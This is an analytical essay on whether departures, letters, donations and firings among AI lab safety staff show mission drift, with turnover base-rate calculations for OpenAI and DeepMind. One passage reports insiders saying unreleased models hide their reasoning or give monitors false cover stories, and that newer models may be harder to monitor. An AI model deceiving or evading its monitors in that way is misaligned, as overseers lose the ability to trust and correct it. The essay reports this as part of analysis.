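Neither SignalFire nor Zeki has published figures for safety staff. At a large lab, that group is small enough to lose many of its members without much effect on the overall attrition rate. Suppose a lab has 2,000 technical employees, 60 of whom work on safety, and 10% of everyone leaves in a normal year. That is 200 people, including six from safety. If half the safety staff leave in one year and everyone else leaves at the usual rate, departures rise to 224 and the attrition rate goes from 10% to 11.2%, a change well within the errors that late profile updates can cause.

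A separate retention figure for safety staff looks feasible. Zeki already sorts DeepMind's leavers by expertise, with categories such as computer vision and robotics. A data firm could probably identify many safety researchers through their papers, though job titles wouldn't be enough. Policy staff and product testers would be harder to find, since they publish less.

A more basic gap is that the profiles don't show why people left. Research on turnover classifies departures by whether the employer could have prevented them and whether it would have wanted to (Hausknecht and Li, 2015). An observer looking for drift would also need to know whether people left because of how the company was treating its purpose. On LinkedIn, a researcher who quit because the lab had skipped a safety test looks the same as one who took a better offer from Meta, since both profiles show a member of technical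 staff with a start date, an end date and a new employer.

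## Safety-team headcounts compared with ordinary turnover

The best-known figure for losses among safety staff comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. He told Goldman in August 2024 that about 30 people at the company had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left. He said most of the losses had come steadily over that year.

When a safety team loses nearly half its members, some of those people would have left anyway. The loss is evidence of mission drift only if it was larger than ordinary turnover and nothing else explains the excess equally well.

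### Who Kokotajlo counted

Kokotajlo counted only people who worked on the safety of future AGI systems, and he didn't name all 30. Many of them probably belonged to the Superalignment team, which still had about 25 members when OpenAI closed it that May.

The public record fits Kokotajlo's number quite well, although he was one of OpenAI's harshest critics and had quit in April, so he must have learned of the later exits from friends at the company or from public announcements. In the six months to mid-May 2024, at least seven safety researchers left OpenAI: Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Pavel Izmailov and Ryan Lowe. Goldman names eight more who had gone by late August, including Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and the co-founder John Schulman. That makes 15 people, against the 14 that his figures imply, though Kokotajlo may not have counted the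 same ones.

It is less clear who the remaining 16 were. Some Superalignment researchers moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects, and Kokotajlo may or may not have counted them as still working on AGI safety. He may also have included new hires. If three of the 16 had joined during the year, 17 of the original 30 had gone.

OpenAI didn't dispute the number or offer one of its own. A day after the article appeared, Fortune added a statement in which the company said it was proud of its safety record. OpenAI had set up a safety and security committee in May, and in August it appointed Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security, to its board. These steps are slight evidence against drift, but a committee and a director can't do the work of 14 researchers.

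### What ordinary turnover predicts

SignalFire's finding that 67% of OpenAI's hires stay for two years gives a rough base rate. If everyone has the same risk of leaving in every month, then:

**share still employed after t months = 0.67^(t/24)**

If 67% of a group stays for 24 months, 12.5% should leave in the roughly eight months from January to late August (1 − 0.67^(8/24) = 0.125), or about 4 people out of 30.

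If people also decide independently of each other, the chance of exactly *k* exits is C(30, *k*) × 0.125^*k* × 0.875^(30 − *k*), where C(30, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 30. Summing this for *k* from 14 to 30 gives the chance of 14 or more exits, which is about 5 in a million. If the exits actually happened over twelve months, ordinary turnover would produce about 5, and the chance of 14 or more is about 3 in 10,000.

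The July 2021 paper on AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins, had 29 named authors. By August 2026, 13 of them (45%) had left the company, according to the Zeki analysis that Nolan reported. Kokotajlo's group lost almost the same share, 47%.

However, it took about five years for 45% of the AlphaFold authors to leave. At DeepMind's two-year retention rate of 78%, 46% of any group would leave in five years, since 0.78^(60/24) is 0.54. For 29 people that means about 13 exits, which matches the actual number. A headline saying that nearly half the team had left would have been accurate for both groups, but only OpenAI's AGI safety staff left at an unusual rate, about 61% a year compared with about 11% for the AlphaFold authors.

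### How much the assumptions matter

A chance of 5 in a million is far too precise for an estimate based on "about 30" and "about 16". The table shows the result for OpenAI under more forgiving assumptions.

| Assumptions | Exits expected | Exits counted | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight months, company-wide risk | 3.7 | 14 | 0.0005% |
| Twelve months | 5.4 | 14 | 0.03% |
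| Eight months, but people leave in pairs | 3.7 | 14 | 0.1% |
| Eight months, but four of the 14 only changed teams | 3.7 | 10 | 0.3% |
| Eight months, with twice the company-wide risk | 7.0 | 14 | 0.4% |
| Twelve months and twice the risk | 9.9 | 14 | 8% |
| Twelve months, twice the risk and only ten exits | 9.9 | 10 | 55% |

No single correction makes the loss look ordinary. Two together raise the chance of such a loss under ordinary turnover to 8%, and with three, the group lost almost exactly as many people as ordinary turnover would predict. The last row is hard to believe, because the public names suggest more than ten exits and Kokotajlo placed the exodus in 2024. But the table shows that the case for an unusual loss depends on several assumptions being roughly right at once.

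The assumption that the risk of leaving is constant is probably wrong. The risk can vary a lot within the two years SignalFire's measure covers, and people have a reason to wait for their first anniversary, when their equity starts to vest. Anyone OpenAI hired for the new Superalignment team in the summer of 2023 would have reached that anniversary in the summer of 2024, during the exodus. This could explain a few of the exits, though not those of long-serving employees like Schulman.

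A company-wide rate may also not apply to AGI safety staff. Well-known researchers get more job offers than most employees, so the table includes rows with twice the risk of leaving. The group's normal exit rate would have to be about 43% a year, compared with 18% for the company, for 14 exits in eight months to have even a one-in-twenty chance.

People also didn't decide independently. Exits from one team tend to cluster, although Kokotajlo told Goldman that these weren't "a coordinated thing". If the 30 people had formed 15 pairs who always left together, the chance of 14 exits would be over 250 times higher than if each person had decided independently.

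Kokotajlo also made his count because people had already noticed an exodus, and anyone who looks at enough teams will eventually find one that lost many people by chance. If observers would have noticed a similar loss in any of 100 combinations of team and period, the chance of finding at least one by luck is about 0.05% on the original assumptions and about 3% if each period lasts twelve months. It is 36% if each period lasts eight months and team members have twice the company-wide risk of leaving.

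Whether turnover among the AlphaFold authors looks unusual depends on when counting starts. Ten had left before the summer of 2026, slightly fewer than ordinary turnover predicts. That summer, three of the remaining 19, John Jumper, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, went to Anthropic within about three months. Ordinary turnover predicts fewer than one exit in that time, and the chance of three is about 2%. A reporter who began counting in June 2026 could therefore have written about an exodus from a group whose five-year losses were normal.

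The petition supporting Sam Altman allows a better base rate for OpenAI, drawn from the same company in the same months. Even counting every employee who didn't sign as having left, OpenAI's known losses ten months later were only about 14%. At that rate, about 4 of 30 people would leave, and the chance of 14 or more leaving would be about 2 in 100,000. Some departures may be missing because of outdated profiles, and a few of the AGI safety staff are presumably among the signers. Still, this comparison accounts for anything that affected the whole company that year, such as a chance to sell shares.

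Ordinary turnover is therefore a poor explanation for the departures from OpenAI's AGI safety staff in 2024. The departures don't establish mission drift, though, because a company can lose half a team for other unusual reasons. The 0.03% figure is the chance of seeing so many exits under ordinary turnover, not the chance that OpenAI had kept to its purpose.

### Large offers and valuable shares

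Meta's enormous pay offers came too late to explain the losses of 2024. Meta recruited for its superintelligence unit in the summer of 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg often made offers personally to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop. Dario Amodei refused to match the offers, arguing that this would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached, and said his staff were staying anyway.

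If that is right, it suggests that employees care about more than pay, though Amodei would have been unlikely to announce a large number of departures. Anthropic's shares were also rising quickly, so an engineer who turned down Meta in 2025 may have been loyal to the mission or may have expected to make more money by staying.

Money is a much better explanation for the departures from Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up that Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI. In January 2026, three members of its founding team, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, returned to OpenAI. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the start-up's employees said that the exits "have more to do with money than otherwise" and that some people were getting "insane packages" to return (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*).

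The same article suggests other reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic had talked about listing their shares within a year or two, so their equity looked safer than a young company's. A start-up may struggle to get enough chips for its research. Some employees had also been frustrated by the lack of a clear product plan, although the former researcher said this had been resolved. Zoph's case is less clear, because Murati told staff that she had dismissed him for "unethical conduct", while OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, wrote that she didn't share those concerns.

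These departures have little to do with safety, so they are a useful comparison. Thinking Machines lost several of its most important people within months, though it was less than two years old, had raised about $2 billion and had released one product. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence also lost its co-founder Daniel Gross to Meta. That lab had nothing to sell, so commercial drift is an unlikely reason for him to leave.

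For OpenAI's AGI safety staff in 2024, equity was mostly a reason to stay, or at least to leave politely. This incentive was weaker for those who joined other labs, because they could replace what they gave up.

A coming stock market listing can also make money either a less likely or a more likely motive for leaving. In July 2026 OpenAI said that one of its top safety and policy executives would leave on the 24th (Chang 2026, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*). Someone who quits while a company is preparing to go public usually gives up unvested shares just before they become easy to sell, so money is a less obvious motive. But if a rival that is also about to list offers shares of its own, money becomes a more likely motive.

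### Reorganisation and exhaustion

The closure of the Superalignment team is the strongest rival explanation for the 2024 exits. All eight later departures that Goldman names came after Sutskever and Leike had resigned and OpenAI had broken up the team. People who suddenly have a new manager and a new project often think about leaving, whether or not their employer still cares about the old team's purpose.

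This explanation doesn't rule out mission drift, since closing a safety team can be part of moving staff away from a company's purpose. But the eight later exits look more like responses to one event than eight separate judgments about OpenAI.

DeepMind reorganised the AlphaFold group as well. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of the paper's authors during the previous year, as Nolan recounts. Some went to work on Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, and others to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs. Jumper, Adler and Pritzel left around the end of that year. A reorganisation and then a cluster of exits is the same order of events as at OpenAI, and here the group had nothing to do with AI safety. (Anyone who moved to Isomorphic Labs may be among Zeki's 13 exits without having left Alphabet.)

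Burnout is harder to assess. Kokotajlo said that people were "sort of individually giving up", which could describe exhaustion as easily as a loss of faith in OpenAI. But engineers working towards product launches get exhausted too, and far fewer of OpenAI's other employees left during the same months. For safety staff, the two causes may be hard to separate, because someone who spends a year asking for chips without getting them could well burn out because the company's priorities have changed.

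Kokotajlo said he couldn't speak for everyone who had left, but he suspected that most of them shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready to handle it. He also thought that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained too much influence over what researchers could publish, and that people focused on AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized".

At least one of the people Goldman names gave a different account. When Schulman left for Anthropic in August 2024, he wrote on X that he wanted to focus on alignment and do more hands-on technical work, and that lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. He co-founded the company and may have wanted to be kind to it, but his statement is direct evidence of his motives, whereas Kokotajlo was guessing at them.

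### What DeepMind's staff told reporters

The best evidence on how motives mix comes from DeepMind. Nolan interviewed three current and two former employees, who described several reasons for the recent departures:

- Meta, Microsoft and other rivals were making offers with a lot of cash.
- OpenAI and Anthropic could offer shares ahead of their stock market listings.
- Morale was sinking.
- People were frustrated about Google's position in the AI race.

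DeepMind's turn towards products was another reason for leaving. A former engineer told Nolan that "Anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining an AI research lab", and that Google then suddenly asked them to build products. This account closely fits the textbook description of drift, because it describes staff being moved to commercial work and indicates roughly when that happened. Tom Hurd of Zeki Data noticed that research-minded people were leaving to start their own companies and taking friends with them. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing system AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years, and his new start-up raised $1.1 billion.

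An employee who is frustrated that Google has fallen behind OpenAI in the race probably wants DeepMind to ship better models faster, and might leave because it has not become commercial enough. Exit counts include both this person and the engineer who misses the old research lab, although they object to opposite things. Five interviews can't show which group is larger.

DeepMind's publishing rules matter more for safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI. Researchers found it harder to publish work that might reveal commercially valuable methods or expose weaknesses in Google's products. DeepMind said it was still committed to publishing research. Much of safety researchers' work is finding weaknesses in AI products, so a rule like this could drive them out even if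 the company meant only to protect its secrets. Miles Brundage gave limits on publishing as a main reason for leaving OpenAI.

These interviews also show a limit of the base-rate comparison. The AlphaFold authors left in ordinary numbers, but some may still have left because DeepMind had changed. SignalFire calculated the ordinary rate from people who joined shortly before or during the period when, according to the engineer, the company was turning into a product business. If drift was already pushing people out, it lowered the 78% retention rate, and a team could lose many people to drift without standing out. Drift could have lowered OpenAI's 67% in the same way, so the AGI safety group's losses may be even more unusual than they look.

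### What destinations reveal

A former employee's next job is easier to find out than their motives, and sometimes it rules a motive out. People who leave a rich company for a nonprofit or independent work are very unlikely to be doing it for the money. Kokotajlo, Brundage, Rosie Campbell and Steven Adler all made that choice after leaving OpenAI. They may mainly have wanted to speak and publish freely, as Brundage did, so their choice doesn't show that they thought the company had drifted.

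A move to another lab's safety team, like Leike's to Anthropic, suggests that the person still wants to do the same work and thinks the new employer is a better place for it. Distrust of OpenAI may have encouraged such moves, as Lazzaro (2024) argued in May 2024 after former board member Helen Toner said that Altman had misled the board about safety and had not told it in advance about the launch of ChatGPT. A year later, Fortune (2025) suggested that Anthropic's commitment to safety had also attracted some top engineers.

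These moves are hard to interpret as a judgment on OpenAI because Anthropic turned out to be an extremely lucrative place to work. Nobody could have known this in the summer of 2024, but researchers could see that a young lab's equity might grow faster than OpenAI's. A safety researcher who moved to Anthropic that year may have had strong moral and financial reasons, and the move alone can't show which mattered more.

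Moves from Anthropic to OpenAI get less attention. Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic in February 2026 to become OpenAI's Head of Preparedness, a job that OpenAI had advertised at $555,000, according to *OpenAI Fills Safety Job Listed at $555,000 With Anthropic Hire* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg story. He might have wanted the promotion or the salary. He might also have thought he could prevent more harm at OpenAI because its safety work was weaker. A careless company can attract safety researchers for that reason, so even a steady flow of them into a lab wouldn't prove that the lab was behaving well.

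The three researchers who returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines are also evidence against treating an exit as a verdict on the company. Zoph left OpenAI in September 2024, at the same time as Murati. About sixteen months later he returned, reporting to the executive in charge of its products, so he didn't leave because OpenAI had become too commercial for him to work there.

For comparison, 60% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, and few of them worked on safety. Moving to a rival lab is therefore normal for departing AI researchers, and an observer should learn little from it. Moving to a nonprofit is much rarer among capabilities researchers and so is more informative, though it may partly reflect that nonprofits have many more jobs for people who study AI risk than for people who train models.

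Nobody has published a complete list of where the 14 people in Kokotajlo's count went next. Such a list would help show why they left. If most of them had gone straight to safety jobs elsewhere, general exhaustion and a loss of interest in safety would be unlikely causes. If half had taken product jobs at higher pay, Kokotajlo's interpretation would look much weaker.

### Counts of safety staff since 2024

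A team that loses half its members can recover if the company hires replacements, and a count of exits would not show that. The labs mostly don't say how many safety staff they have.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, surveyed AI companies on the approximate number of full-time technical staff on each safety research team, with each person to be counted only once. According to the institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), OpenAI answered that it had "multiple teams" and gave no number. Elon Musk's xAI reported three people on AI safety engineering and one on product safety. The Chinese company Zhipu said the matter was confidential.

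Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, disclosed more in the next edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), published that December. It reported 20 to 30 people across its evaluation, safety and post-training teams, but post-training staff also work on making models more useful. OpenAI named its two heads of safety research and listed seven areas of work, including interpretability and the detection of scheming. Anthropic listed several teams and mentioned its origin "as a safety research lab", but neither company gave a number. Google DeepMind left the question blank.

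In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the number of people making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, she counted roughly 373 of them among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Mentat says around 200 of them work at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, and points out that the column doesn't define a safety role.

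| Date | Company | Safety staff | Who counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | OpenAI | About 30 | People working on AGI safety |
| August 2024 | OpenAI | About 16 | The same group |
| July 2025 | xAI | 4 | Technical staff on two safety teams |
| December 2025 | Z.ai | 20 to 30 | Evaluation, safety and post-training teams |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | About 200 | Undefined |
| March 2026 | xAI | 2 or 3 | Undefined |
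| March 2026 | Four labs together | About 373 | Undefined |

Counts of 16 and 200, taken nineteen months apart, don't establish that OpenAI's safety staff grew that much, because they may cover different kinds of work. Kokotajlo counted only people working on AGI, while the later figure may include those who stop ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice today. Estimates limited to researchers on a lab's published technical safety agenda are far lower, at around 15 for OpenAI in 2025. The available numbers are consistent with OpenAI having replaced everyone it lost in 2024, but also with it having replaced nobody and hired many people to work on product safety.

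Safety staff's share of all employees is somewhat more useful than a raw count, provided the definition of safety staff stays the same. If OpenAI had about 200 safety staff in March 2026 and a little over 4,000 employees, safety's share was just under 5%. Within days of Olson's column, news reports said that the company planned to nearly double its headcount that year. It would have to hire almost 200 more safety staff to keep the share from falling. If it hired none, the share would drop to about 2.5% even if no safety staff left.

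Job advertisements can't show how large a safety team is. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, warns that a team with 20 open positions could be large and growing or might not exist yet. One advertisement can also lead to ten hires or to none.

The survey was not much more informative by the summer of 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that only five of the nine companies completed it and that xAI did not. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found no evidence that xAI had "a meaningful safety team".

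A company with so few safety staff cannot have an exodus as large as the one Kokotajlo described at OpenAI. If all four of the people xAI reported in 2025 had quit, it would have lost its entire technical safety staff, but that would still be less than a third of the number who left OpenAI in 2024. An observer who ranked labs by how many safety researchers had left would therefore put xAI ahead of OpenAI, even though OpenAI had hired about 30 people to work on AGI safety.

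## Staff who stayed and staff who were dismissed

Many colleagues of the safety researchers who left OpenAI or Anthropic with public warnings had seen much the same things and stayed. If the people who left were right, some of those who stayed should be worried too, and in 2026 many of them said they were.

### The July letter

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone can understand or control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

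akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list that day, when it had 1,134 signatures: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a few from smaller companies. Nearly a quarter were anonymous. The total later passed 1,300.

To estimate what share of each company's staff had signed, Andrew Trask divided its signatures that evening by its headcount on LinkedIn, and thezvi quotes the results in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

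| Company | Share of staff | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

The headcount for OpenAI looks too high. The company probably had between 4,000 and 8,000 employees in July, based on its size in March and its hiring plans, which would mean that between 4% and 9% of them signed. The DeepMind figure compares signatories from all of Google, including its cloud business, with a headcount that seems to cover only DeepMind. Anthropic's staff were probably still the most likely to sign, but by a smaller margin than the table suggests.

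About nine in ten employees didn't sign the letter, even at Anthropic. Some presumably disagreed with it, and others may have been busy or never seen it.

Signing was also unusually easy, because the organisers chose wording that a wide range of people could accept. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* names the organisers as two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. thezvi thinks the broad wording was the right choice, but Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about superintelligent AI, complained that the statement was "softpedaling" the danger. The signatories didn't ask any company to slow down now, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that many of them "don't want a pause".

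Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders signed the letter, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, so employees who signed were not defying their leaders. Both companies endorsed the letter after it came out. Sam Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter is good evidence that many people at the labs are frightened of the AI race, but weak evidence that any particular lab has abandoned its purpose.

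Some signatories went further in their comments. Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness for misaligned AI at OpenAI, wrote that the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that the pace pressures labs "to cut corners on safety". His comment is closer to a complaint about conduct, though he didn't say that Anthropic had done so.

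An earlier letter was a better example of staff opposing their own employers. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that in February 2026 more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees publicly supported their competitor Anthropic's refusal to let governments use its AI for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI at the time, so the employees were objecting to a decision their own managers had yet to make. Soon afterwards, OpenAI announced the defence agreement over which Caitlin Kalinowski resigned.

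The July list also makes it harder to divide people into those who stayed and those who left. Jacob Coxon signed it as an Anthropic employee six weeks before he resigned, and David Robinson signed it two months before he left OpenAI. Jan Leike, William Saunders and Todor Markov had already left OpenAI and signed as Anthropic employees. A survey of worried staff in July would have correctly counted Coxon and Robinson as having stayed.

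### Two researchers who backed Coxon

When Coxon resigned in September, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, and Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, backed parts of his thread and kept their jobs. Marks stressed that he was writing in a personal capacity.

Nolan reported that Marks wrote that AI companies keep building these systems because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. In his view, nobody can yet align them reliably, and current techniques can only "nudge AIs towards better behavior". Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

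Hubinger's and Marks's statements are decent corroboration of what Coxon said about his colleagues' beliefs, since both used their own names and had more to lose than someone who was leaving. But those beliefs have little to do with drift, because people hold them at companies whether or not the company has drifted. Neither Hubinger nor Marks accused Anthropic of breaking a promise, and Marks was writing about AI developers in general. Hubinger's estimate of the danger, more than 10% within a decade, isn't unusual for the field. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 10% chance that humans losing control of AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe.

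Hubinger and Marks are also self-selected from a company of around 5,000 people, and both have jobs that involve thinking about how AI could go wrong. An Anthropic engineer who thought Coxon was talking nonsense had less reason to post about it, and reporters would have had less reason to quote the post.

### What employees told Axios

The harshest criticism from current staff is anonymous. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released, because the models have been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some of these models hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others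 want the companies to stop training new models.

Employees also told Mills that they fear executives will choose profits over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. That is hard to reconcile with Marks's remark that concern rises with seniority. Marks may have been thinking of senior researchers and the employees of chief executives, or the complaints may have come mostly from OpenAI. Mills doesn't say how many of the sources worked at each company.

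OpenAI told her it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and pointed out that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

Two dozen people are well under 1% of the two companies' staff, and some of Mills's sources didn't work at either. When they said "many employees", they were estimating what their colleagues thought. People who talk to a reporter about an internal argument usually want one side to win. But these sources had no need to be diplomatic, whereas the people who signed the July letter had to agree on wording that their chief scientist could also sign.

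Their fear is also a forecast that later events can test. If OpenAI or Anthropic keeps its most valuable model off the market for a long time because staff think it is dangerous, that would be strong evidence against drift towards commercial aims. The evidence would be weaker if the company used the model heavily for its own research in the meantime, because, as Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

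### Political donations

Staff can also show that they disagree with their leaders by donating to the other side. Pho and Waldron (2026) analysed political donations in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, opposed Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York who supported states' right to regulate AI safety. OpenAI's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him before his primary in June 2026. At Anthropic, employees and executives gave to the same side.

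Donations have some advantages over letters and interviews as evidence. They cost the donor money, and donors don't have to agree on a text or persuade a reporter to quote them. American campaigns must also disclose their larger donors and those donors' employers, so the records include people who would never post about their work.

Donors are still a poor sample of staff, because the analysis covers the biggest donors, who tend to be rich, and most foreign employees can't legally donate unless they are permanent residents. A dollar total also shows little about how many people agree. Federal law limits what one person can give a candidate but not what they can give an independent group, so $300,000 could come from 100 people or from three.

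The larger problem is that a donation to Bores expresses an opinion about the law, not about how careful OpenAI is. Someone might think OpenAI is very careful and donate because they want regulation to make its rivals careful too. Another donor might like Bores for reasons unrelated to AI. Brockman could oppose state regulation and still sincerely want OpenAI to be safe. The agreement at Anthropic is no easier to interpret, since the company may have earned its employees' trust or may hire people who already share its politics.

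The split at OpenAI would be better evidence of drift if it were new, but one primary can't show whether it is. If employees and executives supported the same sort of candidate in 2022 and different sorts in 2026, at least one of the two groups must have changed.

### Alarm without exits

Anthropic retains staff unusually well, with about 80% of early hires staying two years, yet its employees supplied nearly half the signatures on the July letter. So low attrition doesn't mean employees are calm about what they are building. Before the November listing, many held shares they couldn't yet sell, and some may have thought a less careful person would replace them. A researcher worried about the whole race also gains little by moving to another company in it.

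When staff at a company openly voice alarm but few leave, the more worrying explanation is that something is wrong but doesn't show up in exit counts, because money and a sense of duty keep people from leaving. The other explanation is that staff stay partly because they can speak openly. A company that had given up its purpose would have good reason to silence people who remember it, so tolerating criticism is some evidence against mission drift.

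The right reading depends on how much drift reduces people's freedom to speak. Suppose staff have a 90% chance of being alarmed at a drifting company and a 60% chance at one that isn't drifting, since recent AI progress frightens people everywhere. Suppose also that alarmed staff have a 40% chance of feeling free to say so under drift and an 80% chance without it. The chance of open alarm is then 36% at the drifting company and 48% at the other. An observer who starts with a 30% estimate of drift and hears open alarm should lower that estimate to about 24%. But if staff feel equally free to speak at both companies, the same alarm raises the estimate to about 39%.

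The alarm of 2026 had obvious causes outside any one company's conduct, including very fast progress and the Hugging Face breach, which makes the reassuring reading more plausible for Anthropic. But letting people sign a letter that the chief executive has signed is a weak test of tolerance. A better test is how a company treats someone who objects to a particular decision that would be expensive to reverse, and whether the objection ever changes anything. When two OpenAI employees emailed executives to warn them about poor monitoring, nobody seems to have stopped them, but the company didn't add the protections either.

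### The October dismissals

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, identifies them as Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, researchers who had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Jasmine Wang, a program manager. All three had signed the July letter, and Wang says she coined the word "pacing" in the letter's sense.

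OpenAI said that day that an investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The Journal reported more specifically that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (summarised in Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026).

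A week later the three replied with a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denied leaking to The Information, which had reported in September that OpenAI's newest models might be harder to monitor. They pointed out that the article had hurt their own work. In the letter and in posts on X, they gave these accounts:

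- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the breach independently. He says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove it, and was still waiting when she opened a sensitive message by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes.
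- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. He says he discussed this with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI".

OpenAI responded the next day that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but didn't disclose them. It also didn't link the firings to METR, which is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says he was told.

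The letter is mostly about the people who remained. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the firings and the rumours around them had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They argued that if conduct that was normal in September could get someone fired in October, nobody would know what was allowed. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the firings, employees who don't know what the three did wrong may avoid outside auditors altogether, to be safe.

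If they are right about the chilling effect, silence from OpenAI's staff after October 2026 is less reassuring than it was before, and an employee who still criticises the company under their own name is taking a bigger risk.

Korbak and colleagues were also surprisingly positive about OpenAI. They wrote that until the week of their dismissal, staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that this openness went back to the company's beginning. But Daniel Kokotajlo and Miles Brundage had both complained in 2024 about limits on their research. The three dismissed staff may have been flattering the committees they wanted to persuade, or safety teams may have had more freedom in 2026 than in 2024. In the second case, the alleged silencing of safety staff at OpenAI eased before it got worse.

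### Two earlier cases

OpenAI had fired safety staff in disputed circumstances before. In April 2024, it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher, over an alleged leak. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, he said the leak was a planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing anything sensitive. He had also annoyed executives by sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI said the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal.

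Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive at OpenAI, opposed a planned "adult mode" that would allow pornographic content on ChatGPT. CNN reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired her, alleging that she had discriminated against a male employee. She called the allegation "absolutely false". The company said the firing had nothing to do with "any issue she raised while working at the company".

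| Person | OpenAI's stated ground | What they had been doing | OpenAI's denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Leaking information | Warned the board about security | His concerns did not lead to it |
| Beiermeister, 2026 | Sex discrimination | Opposed "adult mode" | Unrelated to issues she raised |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026 | Mishandling sensitive information | Worked on safety, partly with outsiders | Not about safety or speaking out |

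Safety researchers raise objections as part of their job, so almost any dismissal of one will follow an objection. The similarity between these cases therefore does not by itself show a pattern of retaliation. Suppose a company has 200 safety staff, 90% of whom challenged a decision in the past year, and it fires 2% of the staff for ordinary misconduct. Three or four people will then have lost their jobs after raising a concern, without any retaliation.

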